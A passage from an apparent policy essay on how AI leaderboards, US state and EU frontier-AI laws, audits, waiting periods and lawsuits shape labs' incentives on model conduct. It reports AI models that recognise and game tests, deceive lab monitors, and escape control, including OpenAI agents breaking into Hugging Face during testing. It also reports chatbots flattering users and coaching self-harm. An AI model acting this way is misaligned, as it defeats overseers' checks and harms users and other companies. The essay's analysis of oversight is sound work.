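Disclosure helps readers judge such ties. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is unusually specific. Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue as personal donations from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. It took no money from the companies themselves and says it has done no paid evaluations.

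The policy follows a standard set by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this standard has serious gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't address testers' fear that a harsh report will lose them access to the next model. These gaps are reasons to compare several testers' results, but they aren't evidence that any particular score is biased. FAR.AI and Gray Swan, for example, used different tests and both found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ahead of xAI's.

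### Whether labs respond to conduct scores

The most convincing evidence that conduct scores work would be a lab changing a model and citing a score as the reason, or a weakness disappearing soon after a tester published it. The Safety Index and Gray Swan's tracker are only days old, too new to have had such an effect. Google's Gemini 4 models were already out when the tracker launched, so its publication can't explain why they cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Gray Swan has run public competitions since September 2024, and labs may have learned about weaknesses from those or from private tests.

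The Future of Life Institute has published grades since 2024, which has given companies more time to respond. In the July 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework. But several companies were publishing or updating such frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the deadlines could explain the change equally well. Over the same period, xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The grades did not prevent the four highest-graded companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, from weakening or dropping their pledges to pause development if the risks became too great.

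The New York hospitals that improved most were those the state had singled out for high death rates, which is some reason to expect more from FAR.AI's table. The table lists models from least to most secure, so the least secure gets the most attention. FAR.AI also plans to test new models as labs release them. If the next versions of Grok and Gemini resist the attacks it published but not the ones it held back, their labs will have trained for the test.

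## Laws and rules that could offset the pressure of rankings

A published conduct score influences a lab only if customers, staff or journalists notice it, whereas a law can change the lab's incentives regardless. The main AI laws in America and Europe don't mention leaderboards, but they and some older laws affect what a lab stands to lose by neglecting conduct. Disclosure rules require a lab to publish what it did, and audits check that its account is true. A minimum standard prohibits some behaviour however well the model ranks. A waiting period that binds every lab reduces the reward for skipping tests, and liability makes a lab pay for harm.

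### What labs have to publish

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois later copied much of its wording. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Its main duties apply to labs that have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These labs must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside testing. Labs with less revenue only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, but they too must report serious incidents.

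The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates a state office to oversee the labs, and large labs pay its costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, adds independent audits.

The European Union's AI Act applies to more models. Since August 2025 it has required makers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk. The maker of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a lab can comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both companies.

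| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
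| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These rules deal directly with late safety reports. If SB 53 had applied in 2025 and the models had been above its threshold, Google would have broken it by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before the safety report, and xAI by releasing Grok 4 without one. Calling a release experimental wouldn't have exempted it, because the law covers any model that a lab makes available for others to use. But the law does exempt access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a lab could argue that this covers anonymous trials on Arena. Thousands of people could then use and rate a model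 before the lab had published anything about its risks.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A lab with annual revenue of $500 million earns $1 million in less than 18 hours, and one with $20 billion earns it in 26 minutes. If launching a week early is worth more than $1 million to a lab, the fine alone won't prevent it. The European maximum of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue, however large the company.

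Disclosure can also work through reputation, but only when the public sees what is disclosed. All three states keep incident reports confidential and publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, so customers can't use the totals to avoid the lab with the most incidents. Without confidentiality, a lab might reveal a security hole or be tempted to hide the incident. But confidentiality also means that these reports do little to raise $v$, the reward for conduct in the two-task model.

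California protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. This would cover a tester who saw managers skip a test promised in the framework, but not one who only thought a new model was too flattering.

### What restaurant grades suggest about disclosure

The best-known evidence for disclosure comes from restaurants. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene letter grades, which restaurants displayed in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%, and Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, not just that diners had switched to clean ones.

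Ho (2012) was much less impressed. *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade. In New York City, a restaurant's score poorly predicted its score at the next inspection. Inspectors there also spent time going back to settle disputed grades instead of visiting the kitchens with the worst hazards.

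Later work undermined the Los Angeles result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Illness fell as the outbreak ended, including in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. With better data, they found no sign that the grades had reduced illness.

Disclosure may still be useful, since New York's hospitals with the worst death rates did improve after the state named them. But a letter grade in a window is about the simplest form of disclosure, and its health benefits are now in doubt. A lab's risk framework may run to dozens of pages, and few customers will read it. An Illinois provision that requires labs to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format could help. Outsiders could use the summaries to build a table comparing what each lab tested and found, although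 the labs may have used different tests.

### Minimum standards

The version of New York's RAISE Act that became law in December 2025 prohibited labs from releasing models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Its sponsor, state senator Andrew Gounardes, had said in a statement from the New York State Senate that the act "ensures no one has an incentive to cut corners". The governor signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, and it has no such prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the replacement cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The earlier version had allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

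California took a similar path. Its governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" compared with that stricter bill.

All three states now let each lab set its own standard. A large lab that breaks its own framework can be liable for a penalty, which makes the framework stronger than a voluntary promise. However, a lab can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab that wanted to shorten its tests because a rival was catching up could lawfully do so by announcing the change. It might also prefer to promise little in the first place, since an ambitious framework creates more ways to break the law.

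The EU comes closer to an enforceable minimum standard. Labs that follow the Code decide what level of risk is acceptable and must not release a model that exceeds it. The European Commission can overrule their judgement, restrict a model, or take it off the market.

If a government set a minimum standard for the conduct of AI models, labs might improve them, just as Texas schools close to the minimum rating responded by teaching weak pupils more maths. But the history of crash tests suggests that manufacturers may improve only what a test covers. Since the 1990s the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, had run tests in which 40% of a car's width hit a barrier, and most new cars eventually did well. In 2012 it added a test in which only 25% of the width hits the barrier, as happens when a car clips a tree or pole. Of the first 11 cars tested,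 all luxury or near-luxury, only three earned one of the top two ratings.

Carmakers then strengthened their designs, but the institute was testing only the driver's side. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn that rating on both. The driver's side improvements were real and probably saved lives, but the test failed to protect front passengers because carmakers knew exactly which corner of the car the institute would hit.

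An AI regulator could expect much the same from labs. If the minimum standard covered only dangerous requests made in English in a single turn, labs would have good reason to fix how their models respond to those, and less reason to check what happens in Hindi or after twenty turns. The remedy is to keep changing the tests and to publish the required conduct but not the test items. The crash tests also show that a standard doesn't always need legal force, because carmakers redesigned their cars to satisfy a private institute whose ratings customers could see.

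### Audits and predictable tests

From 2028, Illinois will require large labs to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the lab has substantially complied with the law, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from requiring companies to document their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work.

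An auditor could discover that a lab promised six weeks of tests and did only one week. The auditor might not discover that a model flatters people or deletes their files, because the audit covers compliance with the framework and reporting rules and doesn't have to include tests of the model's conduct. A lab that promises little in its framework can easily pass the audit.

Audits also require qualified auditors, but few people outside the labs know how to assess a frontier model's safeguards, and the labs are trying to hire them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build up expertise.

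A bigger problem is that the lab will choose and pay its own auditor. Illinois bars the lab and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, where factories picked and paid their auditors, reported pollution clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In that group, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

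Illinois could adopt that system without changing what auditors look for. New York already charges large labs for the cost of its new office, so a common fund for auditors would not be a big step.

Labs currently give outside testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", says Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. An audit law that guaranteed access would remove some of the pressure to please labs. Illinois guarantees auditors access to the documents and other materials they reasonably need, but sets no minimum time for testing a model.

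A product that detects when it is being tested can fool even an honest auditor. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software used signs such as steering, speed and air pressure to detect official emissions tests. The software switched the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company had fitted it to about 11 million cars worldwide by the time American regulators exposed it in September 2015.

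The official test was easy to recognise because every car went through the same routine on rollers in a laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment on board. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of much larger sums to compensate owners and fix or buy back cars. In 2017 the EU added road tests to its approval process.

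Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat on emissions tests, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A regulator can still use a similar remedy, by testing the public version of a model without warning on tasks that resemble real work. None of the American state laws sets up such a programme for regulators.

### Waiting periods before release

A mandatory waiting period before release would reduce what a lab loses by testing carefully. Suppose one lab finishes a model on 1 March and its rival finishes on 10 March. If the first lab tests for 30 days while the rival releases immediately, the first lab launches three weeks after its rival. If both have to wait 30 days, the first lab launches on 31 March and the rival on 9 April, so the first lab keeps its nine-day lead. Neither can gain places in the rankings by testing for less than 30 days.

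According to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, a June 2026 executive order in the United States created a voluntary programme under which labs can submit a new model for federal security review 30 days before public release. A fuller framework was still pending that summer and was expected to cover only the most advanced models.

Because the programme is voluntary, a lab that submits its model could lose a month to a lab that doesn't, so the labs most worried about their rank have the most reason to stay out. OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed models on their own in 2026, but a compulsory period would also bind labs that wouldn't choose to delay. It would need to cover every lab near the frontier, or the labs it left out would gain an advantage.

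Thirty days might not be enough, since testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. And a security review checks for threats such as hacking, so a model could pass it and still flatter its users or invent court cases.

A waiting period before release also does not prevent harm during development. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model can cause harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Preventing such harm requires rules on how labs contain and monitor unreleased models, but the state laws only require labs to describe their approach.

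### Conduct that the frontier laws leave out

California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

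These definitions exclude most of the conduct that leaderboards seem likely to affect. They don't cover a model that talks one person out of taking essential medicine. They also don't cover a thousand models that each do this to one person, because the harm doesn't come from a single incident.

The EU's rules are somewhat wider. The Code requires labs to always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also lists a tendency to hallucinate among the traits that could contribute to a systemic risk. The AI Act bans systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, which is far more serious than praising a bad business plan.

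| Conduct | State frontier laws | EU AI Act and Code | Other law that may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping someone make a biological weapon | Covered | Covered | Criminal law, mainly against the user |
| An agent breaking into another company's computers | Covered only if the potential harm is catastrophic or control fails in specified ways | Covered as a cyber or control risk if severe enough | Unfair competition and public nuisance law |
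| Flattering or encouraging a distressed user | Not covered | Covered only if it amounts to harmful manipulation | Chatbot laws, consumer protection, suits for injury |
| Inventing facts | Not covered | Considered as a possible source of larger risks | Consumer protection, negligence, defamation |
| Refusing harmless requests | Not covered | Not covered | None in most cases |

States have separate rules for some everyday AI behavior. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists companion chatbots and mental health treatment among the subjects of other state bills. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure to stop a chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide. If operators know a user is a child, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is a machine. Anyone harmed by a violation can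 sue for $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater. New York has required similar safeguards since November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

In 2026 New York's legislature also passed a bill for a five-year moratorium on children's toys with built-in chatbots (City & State, 2026). Such laws address the cases where flattery does the most harm, among children and people in crisis. They don't cover a healthy adult whose chatbot tells them they were right in a quarrel, although Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is common and does some harm.

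Writing a rule against that would be hard. A regulator can check whether a chatbot gives a suicide hotline number, but would have to judge case by case whether the chatbot was right to support a user in an argument with a spouse.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

Courts can order a lab to pay damages even where no specific rule applies. By November 2026 at least eight states had sued OpenAI over how ChatGPT behaves, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, and that it pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. No court had decided these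 claims when California filed its own case that month.

In one of the private suits, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide alleged that the company had compressed months of planned safety tests on GPT-4o into a week to launch it before Google's Gemini. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that the boy had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

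Whatever the courts decide, such cases could provide evidence that researchers can't get. A judge can order a company to hand over its launch plans and make its managers testify under oath about why they chose a date. If managers moved a launch to win back first place on Arena, a lawsuit is one of the few ways the public might find out.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026 in a case about OpenAI's agents, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development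 over safety and accountability". This allegation concerns competition and growth in general, and the complaint's opening account doesn't mention leaderboards.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

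The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. That choice makes sense because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving the lab's monitors counts only if this clearly increases catastrophic risk. An attack on one company's servers might meet neither test.

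California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it objects to. This could deter a lab more than a fixed fine, because the amount would grow with the lab's gains from hurrying. But the state would have to show which profits came from the risky tests, and that is hard when the same research also produces safer models.

Lawsuits over facts invented by chatbots have had mixed results. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in 2025. The journalist hadn't believed the claim, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong. A Canadian tribunal had earlier ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot on its website had misinformed about a refund. If business customers expect to be held liable for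 a model's mistakes, as Air Canada was, they have a reason to choose an accurate one even if another ranks higher.

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability directive that treats software as a product and holds European labs and importers to stricter liability. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. That harm can include medically recognised psychological damage. Proving what caused a mental illness will still be difficult, so the directive may have more effect on physical injuries than on psychological harm from a model's flattery.

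None of the three state frontier laws gives injured people a new right to sue. New York's act explicitly rules this out, and Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Illinois legislators added a similar amendment late in the process. Enforcement therefore depends on how many cases each attorney general has the staff and the will to bring.

### Objections to regulation

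Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $2 million audit would cost 0.4% of annual revenue for a lab earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $20 billion. The states' revenue threshold exempts labs with revenue below $500 million from the most expensive duties. The EU has no such threshold for models with systemic risk. Its maximum fine of €15 million would be 30% of annual revenue for a lab earning €50 million, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

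Different rules in each place add to the cost. All three state laws reduce this problem by letting regulators accept incident reports that meet an equivalent federal standard. The White House has gone further by trying to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A comprehensive federal bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in November 2026, Barmann reports.

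Delaying releases can also harm people. If a new model diagnoses illnesses more accurately, a 30-day wait deprives patients of a month of better diagnoses. A wait can also delay safety improvements. When OpenAI found that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was flattering people, it restored the previous version within days. A rule that made every change wait 30 days would have left the flattering model in place for a month, so any waiting period needs an exception for rollbacks and urgent fixes.

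Mark Zuckerberg has argued that delaying American models by even a month could erode the country's lead, Captain Compliance reports. Justin Boitano of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, said the rest of the world wouldn't slow down if America did. This objection is strong against rules that bind only domestic labs. It is weaker against the state laws. New York's act, for example, covers any model developed, deployed or operated in the state, including those of foreign companies. But a foreign lab with less than $500 million in revenue would escape the main duties, and no state can easily stop people from downloading an open-weight model. The objection also has little force against disclosure and audits, because they delay a release much less than a waiting period does.

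Labs can also adjust their behavior to a legal threshold, as Chicago's schools did to the pass mark. The thresholds in the American laws are based on computing operations, so a lab with more efficient methods could build a leading model using fewer than 10²⁶ operations and not have to report on it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, which should help if legislators act on them.

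Another gap, which will be harder to close, is that a lab has to publish a new report only when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The lab's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial. The update that made GPT-4o flatter people, for example, came without a new model name. A lab that wanted to avoid reports could release more of its changes as updates, and voters on Arena would still reward the improvements.
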